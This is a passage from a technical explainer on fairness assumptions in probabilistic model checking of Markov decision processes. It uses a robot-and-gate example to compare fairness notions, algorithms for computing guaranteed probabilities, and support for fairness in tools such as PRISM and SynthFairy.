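At the gate, weak and strong fairness of "open" have the same effect. While the robot stays in "wait", "open" is available at every step, so both conditions exclude a keeper who always holds and one who opens ten times and then holds forever. Both allow a keeper who holds a thousand times before each opening. They also allow a keeper who diverts at once, because "open" is never available again. Unconditional fairness doesn't suit this model because the keeper can't open for the robot again once it is served, so every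 successful run violates the condition.

### The robot that paces

Suppose the robot learned in training to pace between two spots, A and B, spending one step at each. At A, the keeper can hold, open or divert. At B, he can't see the robot and can only hold.

A keeper who always holds now satisfies weak fairness, because "open" is available only at every other step and weak fairness doesn't require him to take an action that isn't continuously available. The worst-case probability of service is therefore 0. Strong fairness requires him to open, because "open" is available infinitely often. The worst-case probability is then 0.5 again, which results from the keeper who diverts.

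In Katoen's example, two program threads share a resource. One thread keeps acquiring and releasing it forever while the other waits. The waiting thread could acquire the resource whenever it is free, which happens infinitely often, but not while the first thread holds it. Strong fairness prevents the waiting thread from starving, but weak fairness does not.

Whether weak fairness is enough depends on the robot as well as the keeper. If the robot stood still at A, weak fairness would be enough, and retraining it to stand still may be easier than finding evidence that the keeper is strongly fair.

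Whether weak fairness rules out a keeper who always holds also depends on how finely the modeller describes the keeper's actions. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that weak fairness can fail when a modeller splits one action into two. If "hold" becomes "look at the screen" followed by "wave the robot back", the keeper can't open between the two steps. "Open" is then no longer available without interruption, so a keeper who always holds counts as weakly fair, although nothing at the gate has changed.

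Strong fairness avoids this problem but can demand too much. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves customers at three windows. She can't start on one customer while serving another, so weak fairness allows her to serve window 1 forever. Strong fairness forbids that, but it can also forbid serving the windows in order. The customers at window 3 might turn up each day just after she starts on window 1 and leave just before she finishes with window 2. Most managers would blame the customers for missing their turn, but the clerk's schedule still violates strong fairness, because she could serve them after window 1 infinitely often and never does.

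Strong fairness also takes more memory to implement than weak fairness. For n windows, a strongly fair clerk needs a memory with at least n! states, according to a result that van Glabbeek and Höfner cite, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states compared with 10.

One proposed intermediate condition, "strong weak fairness", requires the clerk to eventually serve any request that stands without interruption and that she has infinitely many opportunities to serve. She satisfies this condition by going round in order. It would also be enough for the pacing robot, provided that the gate keeps the robot's request registered while the robot is at B.

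### Processes, transitions and extreme fairness

The formulas don't specify what the scheduler must be fair to. Van Glabbeek and Höfner define a "task" as a set of transitions (steps from one state to the next) and require the scheduler to be fair to each task. The notions of fairness in the literature then differ mostly in which tasks they choose.

**Process fairness** has one task for each process. This is the natural condition for an operating system, but it has no effect at the gate because holding is one of the keeper's actions. A keeper who always holds gets a turn at every step and so satisfies the condition.

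**Transition fairness** has one task for each transition. In its strong form, if a state recurs infinitely often, the scheduler takes every transition available there infinitely often. *Unified Fairness for Weak Memory Verification* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2023) gives a program that needs this assumption to guarantee termination. One process keeps writing 1 and 2 in turn to a shared variable, and the program ends only when a second process reads a specific one of the two values. A scheduler could let the second process read only while the variable holds the other value. Process fairness allows this scheduler because both processes get infinitely many turns, but transition fairness excludes it.

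In a finite model, strong transition fairness implies strong process fairness. If a process can move infinitely often, at least one of its finitely many transitions must be available infinitely often, so the scheduler takes it infinitely often. The implication fails in an infinite model, and a harmless-looking change can make a model infinite. For example, if the modeller adds a count of the robot's waiting steps to the state, no waiting state recurs. No single transition is then available more than once, so transition fairness excludes no scheduler. A task that contains the "open" transition for every waiting time avoids this problem.

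**Extreme fairness**, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1983, goes furthest. It treats every set of transitions that a first-order formula can describe as a task, such as "open after an even number of steps". Without the restriction to describable sets, no run would be fair in a system that never revisits a state and always offers a choice of two transitions. The transitions that a run does not use would form a task that is available at every step but never taken.

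Pnueli wanted a condition on runs that would closely approximate what happens with probability 1, so extreme fairness also counts random outcomes as transitions. A run in which the keeper always opens and the robot always lands back in "wait" violates extreme fairness, because the outcome "served" is possible at every step and never occurs. Every extremely fair run of the gate therefore ends in "served" or "lost", but the condition doesn't determine how likely each ending is.

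The table shows what happens to the keeper who always holds:

| Assumption | Robot stands still | Robot paces | Robot stands still, state counts the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong process fairness | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| Weak fairness of "open" | excluded | admitted | excluded |
| Strong fairness of "open" | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Strong transition fairness | excluded | excluded | admitted |
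| Extreme fairness | excluded | excluded | excluded |

### From fair runs to fair schedulers

All these conditions describe single runs, but in an MDP one scheduler can produce many runs, depending on chance. Under the usual definition, a scheduler is fair if its runs are fair with probability 1. The keeper in the first section whose chance of opening halves at each step is not fair in this sense, because there is a positive probability that he never opens.

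A stricter definition requires every run to be fair, including those of probability 0. *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* gives an example where the difference matters. Two processes start in state X. A turn moves a process from X to Y, while a process in Y stays there or returns to X, with probability 1/2 each. To keep the processes from ever being in Y together, a scheduler can move one of them to Y and give it every turn until it is back in X, then do the same with the other. With probability 1, this works and both processes get infinitely many turns. But it is possible for one process to stay in Y forever while the other never gets another turn, so the scheduler fails the stricter definition.

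A scheduler that is fair on every run must eventually give up in each round. If it gives up after i attempts in round i, the processes meet in Y with probability about 0.71. If it allows ten more attempts in every round, the probability falls below 0.001. Allowing still more attempts brings it arbitrarily close to 0, so both definitions give the same worst-case probability, 0, in this example. No real operating system would lengthen its rounds without limit. Bounded fairness excludes this behaviour by limiting how many times in a row a scheduler may ignore an option.

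*Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness* (Baier and Kwiatkowska, 1998) built fairness into a logic for promises of service and gave its formulas three interpretations. Once a scheduler has resolved the free choices, the resulting computation tree branches only at random outcomes. The standard interpretation covers all such trees. The other two cover only fair trees, with "fair" meaning fair with probability 1 in one and fair on every run in the other. At the gate, P≥0.5 [ F served ] holds under both fair interpretations.

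Whichever definition of fairness is used, the assumption must be realisable, meaning that from every state some scheduler satisfies it with probability 1. For a model without probabilities, Katoen instead requires that every finite beginning of a run can continue as a fair run. In the gate example, unconditional fairness of "open" is unrealisable because nobody can open the gate for a robot that is already in "served". No scheduler then satisfies the assumption, so a verifier could "prove" both that the robot is always served and that it is always lost. Katoen also warns that an unrealisable assumption can change the verdict on safety requirements.

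Leslie Lamport, commenting on his paper *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, calls this condition, which he names "machine closure", the only sensible formal definition of fairness. The condition is usually easy to meet. In a finite MDP, a scheduler that picks uniformly at random among the available options satisfies strong fairness of every option with probability 1. For infinite models without probabilities, van Glabbeek and Höfner construct a fair run with a priority queue of tasks, provided that only countably many tasks are available in each state.

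### Treating free choices as unknown chances

Another proposal replaces the condition on infinite runs by ordinary probability. The verifier assigns some positive probability to every transition and asks whether the requirement holds with probability 1 whatever these positive numbers are. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this probabilistic fairness. (*Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* uses the same name for schedulers that are fair with probability 1.)

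Suppose the keeper opens with probability o and diverts with probability d at each step, and otherwise holds. The robot then gets through with probability

p = (0.9o + 0.5d) / (0.92o + d)

which lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.978 for all positive o and d. The robot leaves "wait" with probability 1 whatever the two numbers are, so "served or lost" holds under probabilistic fairness and "served" does not.

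Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that probabilistic fairness and strong transition fairness are equivalent for requirements of the form "the system eventually reaches one of these states", provided that each state has at most countably many transitions. The proposal is therefore no more cautious than strong transition fairness.

A common objection is that a slight change in a probability can change whether a property holds with probability 1. *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* gives an example that we can picture as a supervisor who alternates between modes X and Y. The supervisor starts in mode X with one job, and each return from Y to X creates another. The scheduler assigns turns. When a job gets a turn, it splits into two jobs with probability p and finishes with probability 1 − p. The target is a state in which the supervisor is in mode Y and at least one job is unfinished.

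- If p is at most 0.5, each job and its descendants die out with probability 1. A scheduler can give turns to the jobs until none are left, and only then move the supervisor to Y and back. This scheduler is fair with probability 1 and never reaches the target.
- If p is 0.51, the descendants of a job survive for ever with probability 1 − 0.49/0.51, or about 0.04. If the supervisor keeps creating jobs, one family survives sooner or later. A fair scheduler must then give the supervisor a turn while jobs remain, so it reaches the target with probability 1.

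The worst-case probability jumps from 0 to 1. The example shows that fairness with probability 1 is unstable, but it does not directly refute reading free choices as random, because p applies to the model's chance events, not to a free choice.

A second example in the same paper has no scheduler. It starts with two jobs of the same kind, each of which splits with probability p and otherwise finishes, and the target is to have exactly one job left. The probability of reaching the target is 1 for p up to 0.5 and about 0.96 for p = 0.51. If the choice between "split" and "finish" was originally free, a modeller who replaces it with equal probabilities will conclude that the target is reached with probability 1, but the slightest increase in p overturns this result. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's definition protects against this because it requires probability 1 for all positive values of the probabilities,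 a condition this example fails.

The objection does not arise for finite models if the question is whether the system reaches a target with probability 1. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that this requirement holds under strong transition fairness exactly when the target remains reachable from every state the system can get into. The answer depends only on which transitions exist, so changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.51 has no effect, but changing it from 0.01 to 0 removes a transition and may change the answer. Probabilities of reaching the target that are strictly between 0 and 1, such as the gate's 0.5, still depend on the model's transition probabilities.

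Even in a finite model, transition fairness is not enough to match the random reading for more complicated requirements. A keeper who strictly alternates between "hold" and "open" for a robot that always comes back is fair to both transitions, but he never opens twice in a row, which a random keeper would eventually do with probability 1. For general ω-regular requirements, Abdulla and colleagues therefore strengthen the condition so that the choices at a recurring state must follow no discernible pattern. They prove that, under this condition and a limit on delays in memory, the fair and probabilistic versions are equivalent for their programs.

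### Is fairness a reasonable default?

Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a fairness assumption as the belief that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and they see nothing in physics to support it. In their example, Bob keeps telephoning Alice, who at each moment either answers or does something else, such as eating an apple. All the standard notions of fairness they apply to this system guarantee that Bob gets through, even though Alice may have broken up with him and never answer again.

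Verifiers accept fairness assumptions in particular cases. A protocol that resends lost messages can't work over a channel that loses every message, so a verifier looking for other faults in the protocol has to assume that the channel sometimes delivers. If the proof succeeds, it shows that the design's only fault is its reliance on the channel.

They recommend two weaker assumptions as a default. **Progress** means that a system that can take a step eventually takes one. **Justness** adds that if some components can take a step together, at least one of them eventually takes part in some step. Suppose Alice and Bob make one phone call after another in London while Cateline is about to eat a croissant in Paris. Progress alone allows the calls to go on forever without Cateline taking a bite, since the system as a whole keeps taking steps. Justness guarantees that she eventually takes a bite,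 because the calls don't involve her.

Assuming justness leaves the robot's guarantee at 0. Opening the gate requires the keeper, and holding counts as taking part in a step, so a keeper who always holds satisfies justness. Justness would help if opening were the keeper's only action and the scheduler kept him from acting by giving every turn to an unrelated gate.

Topology offers a broader view of fairness. *Defining Fairness* (Völzer, Varacca and Kindler, 2005) defines the class of all fairness properties of a system. This class includes all the popular notions of fairness and any combination of countably many of them. *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems* (Varacca and Völzer, 2006) calls a system "fairly correct" if it meets its specification under some fairness assumption. Equivalently, the runs that meet the specification form a co-meager set, which means "most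 runs" in the topological sense.

A game can explain this sense of "most", which does not involve probability. Two players take turns adding finitely many steps to a run, including the outcomes of chance events. The first player is called the spoiler. A requirement holds for most runs if the second player can always make it true. At the gate, "served or lost" holds for most runs because the second player can add "open, served" if the robot is still waiting. "Served" alone does not, because the spoiler can begin with "divert, lost".

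Bob's telephone calls pass this test too, since the second player can always add a call that Alice answers. The dispute is therefore more about how useful a pass is than about the mathematics. If a specification fails the test, no realisable fairness assumption can make every fair run meet it. Passing shows only that some assumption would work, but the buyer of a robot needs to know which one, and whether the keeper satisfies it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's starting point seems better for a certificate about somebody else's gate.

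Alur and Henzinger, by contrast, argue in *Finitary Fairness* that standard fairness is often needlessly weak because it sets no limit on delays. Lengál, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems (Technical Report)*, give examples of systems that terminate with probability 1 only if such a limit exists.

### Criteria for the choice

The verifier should look for the weakest assumption that gives the required guarantee, because assuming too much and assuming too little have different consequences. Katoen explains that an assumption that is too strong excludes runs that can really happen, so a proof of service may be worthless. If the assumption is too weak, any proof is still sound, but the proof may fail because of an unrealistic counterexample. The verifier can then check whether the real keeper could behave as the counterexample describes.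 The verifier has no such chance to check runs that the assumption excludes, because the analysis never shows them.

This suggests starting with progress and justness and adding fairness only when a counterexample requires it. For models without probabilities, *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) makes assumptions easy to compare by providing a template for them in the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing system behaviour. Each assumption specifies when an obligation to perform an action begins, when it lapses, and what discharges it.

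- Under weak fairness, the obligation begins when the action is available, lapses when the action becomes unavailable, and ends when the action occurs.
- Under justness, it begins in the same way and never lapses, but any action that interferes with the required one discharges it.
- Under weak hyperfairness, it begins as soon as the system could reach the action by steps that the environment cannot block, and lapses only when it no longer could.

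If the pacing robot's own steps count as unblockable, weak hyperfairness would require the keeper to open for it, since the robot can always get back to A. Weak hyperfairness is a demanding assumption despite its name, because it can require a scheduler to steer towards an action that is not yet available.

The assumption should also cover as few options as possible. Van Glabbeek and Höfner distinguish global fairness, which applies one rule to all parts of a system, from local fairness, which a modeller adds for particular tasks. At the gate, assuming fairness of "open" alone is enough. A global rule would also require the keeper to divert infinitely often if the robot waited for ever, which no buyer wants and nobody has a reason to expect.

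Finally, the certificate should name the mechanism or the institution that makes the assumption true. Abdulla and colleagues ask that fairness assumptions not be too ad hoc and that they rest on real-world observation. For the gate, the reasons might look like this:

| Assumption | A reason that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Justness | The robot and the gate run on separate controllers | A shared controller that can starve one of them |
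| Weak fairness of "open" | A timer opens the gate if the robot stands there without a break | A robot that paces and so resets the timer |
| Strong weak fairness of "open" | The gate stores each request until it is served, and the keeper goes through the list in order | Software that drops old requests |
| Strong fairness of "open" | The keeper serves whichever robot is present and stands earliest in a queue, and robots that step away keep their place | A queue that forgets robots when they step away |

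"The keeper is usually helpful" does not belong in this table, because it describes only the keeper's past behaviour. A timer is better evidence because an inspector can find it, read its setting and check that the keeper has no switch to turn it off.

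## Computing the guaranteed probability under fairness

For a finite model and a realisable fairness assumption, an algorithm can compute the guaranteed probability in time polynomial in the size of the model. Two theorems make this possible. One shows that fairness has no effect on the largest probability of reaching a set of states, and the other reduces computing the smallest probability to computing a largest one.

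### The largest probability

Let G be any set of states in a finite MDP. If the fairness assumption is realisable, then from every starting state

max over fair schedulers of P(F G) = max over all schedulers of P(F G)

The earlier advice to leave fairness out of safety clauses rests on this theorem, and the argument given there proves it. Katoen adds that a scheduler with finite memory attains the maximum. In the gate example, the keeper who always opens the gate attains the maximum of 0.978. He is fair because, under him, a robot stays in "wait" forever only with probability 0.

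The theorem applies only to reaching states. For example, the largest probability of staying in "wait" forever is 1 over all schedulers but 0 over fair ones. This matters for a service guarantee because a robot can miss service by staying somewhere forever as well as by getting lost.

### The smallest probability

The second theorem gets round this difficulty by replacing "never reaches G" with "reaches a state where a fair scheduler can keep it away from G". Let Z be the set of states from which some fair scheduler avoids G with probability 1. For strong fairness, Katoen gives the formula

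min over fair schedulers of P(F G) = 1 − max over all schedulers of P(¬G U Z)

where U means "until", so that ¬G U Z describes a run that reaches Z without passing through G first.

The following scheduler shows that the left side can't be larger. It reaches Z before G with the largest possible probability, q. When the robot arrives in Z, the scheduler switches to a fair scheduler that avoids G, so the robot misses G with probability at least q. On runs that don't reach Z, the scheduler can switch to a fair one as soon as the robot has reached G or can no longer reach Z, so the whole scheduler is fair. The fair minimum is therefore at most 1 − q.

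The guaranteed probability also can't be smaller than 1 − q. Under any scheduler in a finite MDP, a run settles with probability 1 into a set of states and options that it keeps using forever. If the scheduler is fair and the run misses G, this set satisfies the fairness assumption and contains no state of G. A fair scheduler could stay in the set forever, so its states belong to Z. Almost every run that misses G therefore enters Z, and the probability of entering Z is at most q.

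The maximum on the right ranges over all schedulers, so once the verifier has computed Z, an ordinary solver that doesn't handle fairness can compute this maximum.

### Fair end components

Runs settle in end components. An end component consists of a set of states and, for each state, at least one of its available options. None of these options can lead out of the set, and a scheduler can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The gate has three end components: "wait" with the option "hold", "served", and "lost". "Open" and "divert" belong to none of them, because both can take the robot out of "wait" for good.

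An end component is fair if a scheduler that keeps using all of its states and options satisfies the fairness assumption. For strong fairness of an option, this means that the component either contains the option or has no state where the option is available. The verifier can find the guaranteed probability as follows:

1. Delete the states in G, and every option that can lead into G.
2. Find the maximal end components of what remains, which are those not contained in a larger one.
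3. Check each component against the fairness assumption, using the original model to see which options are available. If a component has a state where a required option is available but does not contain that option, delete all its states where the option is available. Then return to step 2 with what is left of the component.
4. Collect the states of all components that pass into a set V.
5. In the original model, compute the largest probability q of reaching V before G. The guaranteed probability is 1 − q.

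Deleting states in step 3 is correct because a fair scheduler that never takes the option again must eventually stop visiting the states that offer it. Each deletion removes at least one state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states. Step 5 uses V instead of Z, which gives the same answer because Katoen shows that Z is exactly the set of states from which some scheduler reaches V before G with probability 1.

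*Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) studies the same problem under the name "Streett objectives", which are combinations of strong fairness conditions. Its algorithms also keep sets of states as candidates for "good" end components, then solve an ordinary reachability problem with the union of the good ones as the target.

For the gate with strong fairness of "open", the algorithm first deletes "served", then deletes "open" and "divert" because both can lead to "served". Two end components remain. One is "wait" with "hold", and the other is "lost". The first fails the check because "open" is available in "wait" but is not part of the component, so the algorithm deletes "wait", which leaves nothing of that component. "Lost" passes because "open" is not available there. V therefore contains only "lost".

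The next step is to find the largest probability that the robot gets lost. If the keeper diverts the robot at once, this probability is 0.5. If the keeper always opens, it is 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022, and if the keeper opens once and then diverts, it is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.06. The largest is 0.5, so the guarantee is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

For the robot that paces between A and B, the first two steps leave a component in which the keeper holds at both spots. This component fails under strong fairness because "open" is available at A. Deleting A leaves B, whose only option leads back to A, so no component remains and the guarantee is again 0.5. The component passes under weak fairness because "open" is unavailable at B and so is never continuously available. V then contains A and B, and the guarantee is 0.

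Weak fairness also simplifies the computation. If an end component satisfies a weak fairness condition, so does any larger one containing it, because one state where the option is unavailable is enough to satisfy the condition. The verifier therefore has to check only the maximal components and can skip the deletions in step 3.

The method requires a realisable fairness assumption. In their lecture on *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Baier, Katoen and Parker test for this by checking that every state has a path to a fair end component. One path is enough because, in a finite model, a scheduler that chooses at random will reach a fair end component with probability 1. For the gate, strong fairness of "open" passes the test because "wait" has paths to both "served" and "lost". Unconditional fairness of "open" fails because no end component contains "open".

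The same lecture extends the method to promises about a whole series of requests. The verifier translates a violation, such as "some request goes unanswered forever", into a deterministic automaton and combines it with the MDP. Each state of the combined model records the robot's situation and the automaton's state. The verifier looks for end components in which a scheduler can stay fair while the violation occurs, and computes the largest probability of reaching such a component. The guarantee is again 1 minus this probability. The combined model may be much larger than the original, but the search for end components works the same way.

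### Four values for the gate

The same gate has at least four probabilities of service that someone might report:

| Schedulers considered | Keeper who gives this value | Probability of service |
|---|---|---|
| All, worst case | Always holds | 0 |
| Fair, worst case | Diverts at once | 0.5 |
| One random keeper | Picks each option with probability 1/3 | 1.4/1.92 ≈ 0.729 |
| All or fair, best case | Always opens | 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978 |

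The random keeper is fair, as the previous section noted. This is because an MDP becomes a Markov chain once a scheduler has fixed every choice. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) proves that, in a Markov chain, almost every run that visits a state infinitely often also moves infinitely often from there to each possible next state. But many other keepers are also fair, and 0.729 is not a lower bound for them.

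A model fitted to data can give the highest value in the table. Suppose the log contains openings and holds but no diversions, and the verifier estimates that the keeper opens with probability o and otherwise holds. The robot then gets through with probability 0.9o/0.92o, which is 0.978 for every positive o. A few diversions in the log would hardly change this result, which still rounds to 0.978 if the keeper opens 70% of the time and diverts 0.1% of the time. But the guarantee over fair keepers is 0.5 as long as the keeper can divert, however rarely he has done so.

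Fairness rules out only the keepers who leave the robot waiting forever. The 0.5 comes from the worst thing that a keeper can still do, and changes to the gate show which parts of the system matter:

- If more training raises the robot's success at an open gate from 0.9 to 0.999, the guarantee stays at 0.5.
- If the robot learns to survive the detour 80% of the time, the guarantee rises to 0.8.
- If the gate's owner removes the "divert" option, the guarantee rises to 0.978.

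The worst-case calculation suggests working on the detour. An engineer who looked only at the training log would probably work on the open gate instead, since nearly all the recorded failures happened there.

Fairness doesn't help a robot that comes to harm while it waits. Suppose its battery fails with probability 0.01 during each held step, and a dead battery counts as "lost". A keeper who always holds then loses the robot with probability 1. He still satisfies strong fairness of "open", because the robot doesn't stay at the gate forever. Since "hold" can now lead to "lost", "wait" no longer belongs to any end component. V is still just "lost", but the largest probability of reaching it is now 1, so the guarantee falls to 0. A limit on consecutive holds would help. If the keeper may hold at most ten times in a row, the worst he can do is hold ten times and then divert, which gives a guarantee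 of 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.45.

### An equation with many solutions

Solvers usually don't compare schedulers one at a time. They write an equation for each state that relates its probability to those of the possible next states. At the gate, "served" has the value 1 and "lost" has the value 0. If x is the smallest probability of service from "wait", the equation is

x = min(x, 0.9 + 0.08x, 0.5)

with one term each for "hold", "open" and "divert". Every x from 0 to 0.5 solves this equation. For example, x = 0.3 gives min(0.3, 0.924, 0.5) = 0.3. The "hold" term is the reason, because it says only that x equals itself.

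A common way to solve such equations is value iteration, which starts with a guess, inserts it on the right and repeats with the result. Here the starting value decides the answer:

| Step | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(0, 0.9, 0.5) = 0 | min(1, 0.98, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Second | min(0, 0.9, 0.5) = 0 | min(0.5, 0.94, 0.5) = 0.5 |

Iteration from below, starting at 0, finds the smallest solution, which is the worst case over all keepers, while iteration from above finds the largest, which is the worst case over fair keepers. Both calculations are correct, but iterating from 0 computes the wrong quantity for a certificate that assumes a fair keeper.

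The second theorem explains why the largest solution is the fair one. Let y = 1 − x be the probability of missing service. Its equation is

y = max(y, 0.02 + 0.08y, 0.5)

and every y from 0.5 to 1 solves it. The theorem says that y is a largest probability of reaching V before G, and such a probability is always the *smallest* solution of its equation, here 0.5. The smallest y corresponds to the largest x.

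For this to work, the verifier has to set the values of the states in V to 0 before starting. For example, the only transition from "lost" leads back to "lost", so its equation also only sets its value equal to itself. If iteration started with 1 there, the value would stay at 1, and the calculation would count every lost robot as served.

Two other methods also give the fair value. One is to solve a linear program for the largest x satisfying x ≤ 0.9 + 0.08x and x ≤ 0.5. The "hold" option adds only the condition x ≤ x, which has no effect. The other is to merge each remaining end component into a single state and drop its internal options. At the gate, this removes "hold" and leaves x = min(0.9 + 0.08x, 0.5), whose only solution is 0.5. Both methods are valid only if the verifier has already separated the fair components from the unfair ones, since merging an end component assumes that the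 scheduler will eventually leave it.

### When the robot still has choices

So far the robot's policy has been fixed. Before or during training, a designer may want to know the best result that *any* policy could achieve against a fair environment. This makes the problem a two-player game in which chance decides some of the moves.

*Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) studies games with non-negative rewards in which the system tries to maximize its expected total reward and the environment tries to minimize it. The environment must be fair: with probability 1, if play visits one of the environment's positions infinitely often, it also visits every position the environment could move to from there infinitely often. If the system gets a single reward of 1 for service and no other rewards, its expected total reward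 equals the probability of service.

A small change to the gate example shows how fairness can affect the robot's best decision. Suppose that at each step the robot can either wait at the gate or take the stairs, which lead to service with probability 0.4 and otherwise to "lost". The stairs are best against an unrestricted keeper, because the robot might wait at the gate forever, but the gate is best against a fair keeper, because it guarantees service with probability 0.5. If the fairness assumption is false, the certificate is misleading and the policy is also worse. The robot that waits at the gate may have no chance of reaching service, while the stairs would have given it a probability of 0.4.

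The total reward may be infinite if the game can go on forever, so Castro and colleagues require it to be "stopping under fairness". This means that the game ends with probability 1 for every strategy of the system and every fair strategy of the environment. They give a polynomial-time check:

1. Start with the set of terminal positions.
2. Add every chance position, and every position of the environment, that has at least one possible next position in the set.
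3. Add every position of the system whose possible next positions are *all* in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The game is stopping under fairness exactly when the set contains every position.

The check treats the environment like chance, since a fair environment can't avoid a way out forever. It doesn't treat the system this way, because the system isn't assumed to be fair. The gate game with stairs passes the check. It would fail if the robot could also choose to sleep where it is, because the robot could then sleep forever and no fairness assumption about the keeper would prevent that.

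Castro and colleagues also prove that a game is stopping under fairness exactly when it ends with probability 1 against an environment that chooses uniformly at random. One direction is immediate, because the random environment is fair. For the other, if some fair environment lets the game go on forever with positive probability, then the game can settle in an end component that contains no terminal position and that no environment move leaves. If the system steers towards this component and stays there, play against the random environment also reaches it with positive probability and then never leaves it.

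The equivalence applies only to whether the game ends with probability 1, so a verifier can't use it to compute the value. The gate ends with probability 1 against both kinds of keeper, but the probability of service is 0.729 against the random keeper and 0.5 in the worst fair case. Castro and colleagues mention a similar result by Asarin, Chane-Yack-Fa and Varacca for games without chance, where winning against a fair opponent is equivalent to winning with probability 1 in an MDP.

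In games that are stopping under fairness, the value doesn't depend on which player commits to a strategy first. Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and depend only on the current position. The value is the largest solution, or greatest fixed point, of a set of equations like the one for the gate. The equations take a maximum wherever the system moves and a minimum wherever the environment moves.

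Castro and colleagues find the solution by iterating from above, which requires a starting value at least as large as the solution. They get one by fixing a uniformly random environment and computing an upper bound on what the system could achieve against it. For the original gate, the random keeper's 0.729 could serve as the starting value, and one iteration lowers it to 0.5.

They warn that these results may fail if the fair player wants a large total. Suppose such a player earns 1 each time he goes round a loop and may leave at any time. Fairness requires him to leave eventually, but he can go round as often as he likes first, so there is no best strategy and no finite value. A player who wants a small total would leave at once.

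### A robot, a drone and their running times

Castro and colleagues implemented their method in a prototype called SynthFairy and tested it on two kinds of game. In the first, a robot crosses a grid and collects a reward in each cell, while a traffic light controls its moves. Yellow forces the robot sideways, green forces it forward, red stops it, and when the light is off, the robot chooses. A light that always shows yellow would keep the robot in one row forever, but a fair light must eventually turn green. The robot may fail to move, and in some versions the light may fail and turn off.

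In the second game, a drone photographs points on a road network. A human operator controls the camera and, at some points, the route. The operator can keep the drone circling for a better picture, but fairness rules out circling forever. At each checkpoint the operator hands the route back to the drone with a fixed probability.

Each row below covers three randomly generated maps and several settings of the failure and handover probabilities:

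| Game | States | Expected total reward | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light that never fails, 60 × 8 grid | 2,540–2,614 | 26.66–56 | 9–16 |
| Light that never fails, 120 × 16 grid | 10,161–10,249 | 48.88–112 | 96–149 |
| Light that may fail on any signal, 60 × 8 grid | 5,064–5,212 | 44.87–277.17 | 22–54 |
| Light that may fail on any signal, 120 × 16 grid | 20,290–20,466 | 88.33–578.13 | 297–723 |
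| Drone, 6 points | 302–1,148 | 11.15–20.49 | 1–25 |
| Drone, 8 points | 3,167–8,289 | 17.11–42.21 | 27–209 |
| Drone, 10 points | 11,212–21,153 | 16.2–42.13 | 261–892 |

The computer was a MacBook Air with 4 GB of memory. The largest of these modest models took about a quarter of an hour, so the method is practical for a planning problem of this size but far from able to handle a detailed simulation of a building. The time doesn't depend only on size. The drone game with 11,212 states took 261 to 656 seconds, while grids with about 10,200 states took at most 149 seconds.

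On every map, when the light never fails, a robot that fails to move half the time earns 1.8 times as much reward as one that fails a tenth of the time, because a robot that fails to move stays in its cell and collects the reward again. These numbers are correct for the game as defined, but nobody would want to certify the less reliable robot as the better one. The drone results are easier to interpret. On every map, the expected reward is higher when the operator hands over the route with probability 0.5 than with probability 0.1.

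No policy can guarantee a higher probability than the game's value against the same fair environment. If that value is below what the buyer requires, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the options available to the robot or the environment. If the value is high enough, the trained policy still needs its own check, because training may not have found the best strategy.

### What the tools support

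PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, has a command-line switch, `-fair`, that applies fairness constraints when checking a P formula on an MDP (*Other options*, current PRISM manual). The switch covers probabilities, so it isn't a substitute for SynthFairy on expected rewards.

The manual page doesn't define the constraints. According to a reply on PRISM's user forum, signed Dave, they follow Baier and Kwiatkowska's notion of fairness. This is the simple form from the first section, which covers every option of every recurring state. The tool needs no information about processes, so the switch also works on a model imported as a bare list of states and transitions.

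The `-fair` switch is convenient but may apply a stronger assumption than the one on the certificate. Suppose the keeper can also send the robot from "wait" to a bench, where he can either leave it sitting or call it back. If the only assumption is strong fairness of "open", he can leave the robot on the bench forever, because "open" isn't available there. The bench is then a fair end component, and the guarantee is 0. With `-fair`, he must also keep calling the robot back, and the guarantee is 0.5. A verifier who uses the switch should therefore state on the certificate that the assumption covers every option in every state.

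A verifier who wants fairness for one option only can put the assumption into the formula. PRISM's *Property Specification* lists linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G and F used for the fairness conditions above, among the notations that the tool supports. If a variable records whether the keeper's latest choice was "open", the question for the gate becomes

Pmin [ (GF wait → GF opened) → F served ]

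where Pmin means the smallest probability over all schedulers. A keeper who always holds makes the condition in brackets false, so his runs count as successes and he no longer lowers the minimum. For a realisable assumption this gives the same value as the second theorem, which at the gate is 0.5. An unrealisable assumption can make the formula true for no good reason, so the verifier should run the realisability test first.

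The output is also worth checking for plausibility. The forum reply was to a user whose property, written to consider only fair runs, returned a minimum of minus infinity. Dave attributed this to a bug. The user's run with `-fair` seemed to give the right result.

The second theorem gives another method that works in tools with no fairness option. The verifier finds V with a separate program, marks its states in the model, and computes the largest probability of reaching them before G. Any tool that computes maximal probabilities for MDPs, including Storm, can do this last step.

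The solver's numerical settings can also affect the computed probability. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the default method for MDPs is value iteration, which stops when two successive results differ by less than 10⁻⁶. Two successive results can be this close while both are far from the answer. Suppose a robot gets through with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventually getting through is 1, but value iteration starting from 0 reaches only 10⁻⁷ after the first step and would stop there if the threshold were absolute. By default, PRISM uses a relative threshold and reports an error after 10,000 steps without convergence, which would prevent this particular mistake.

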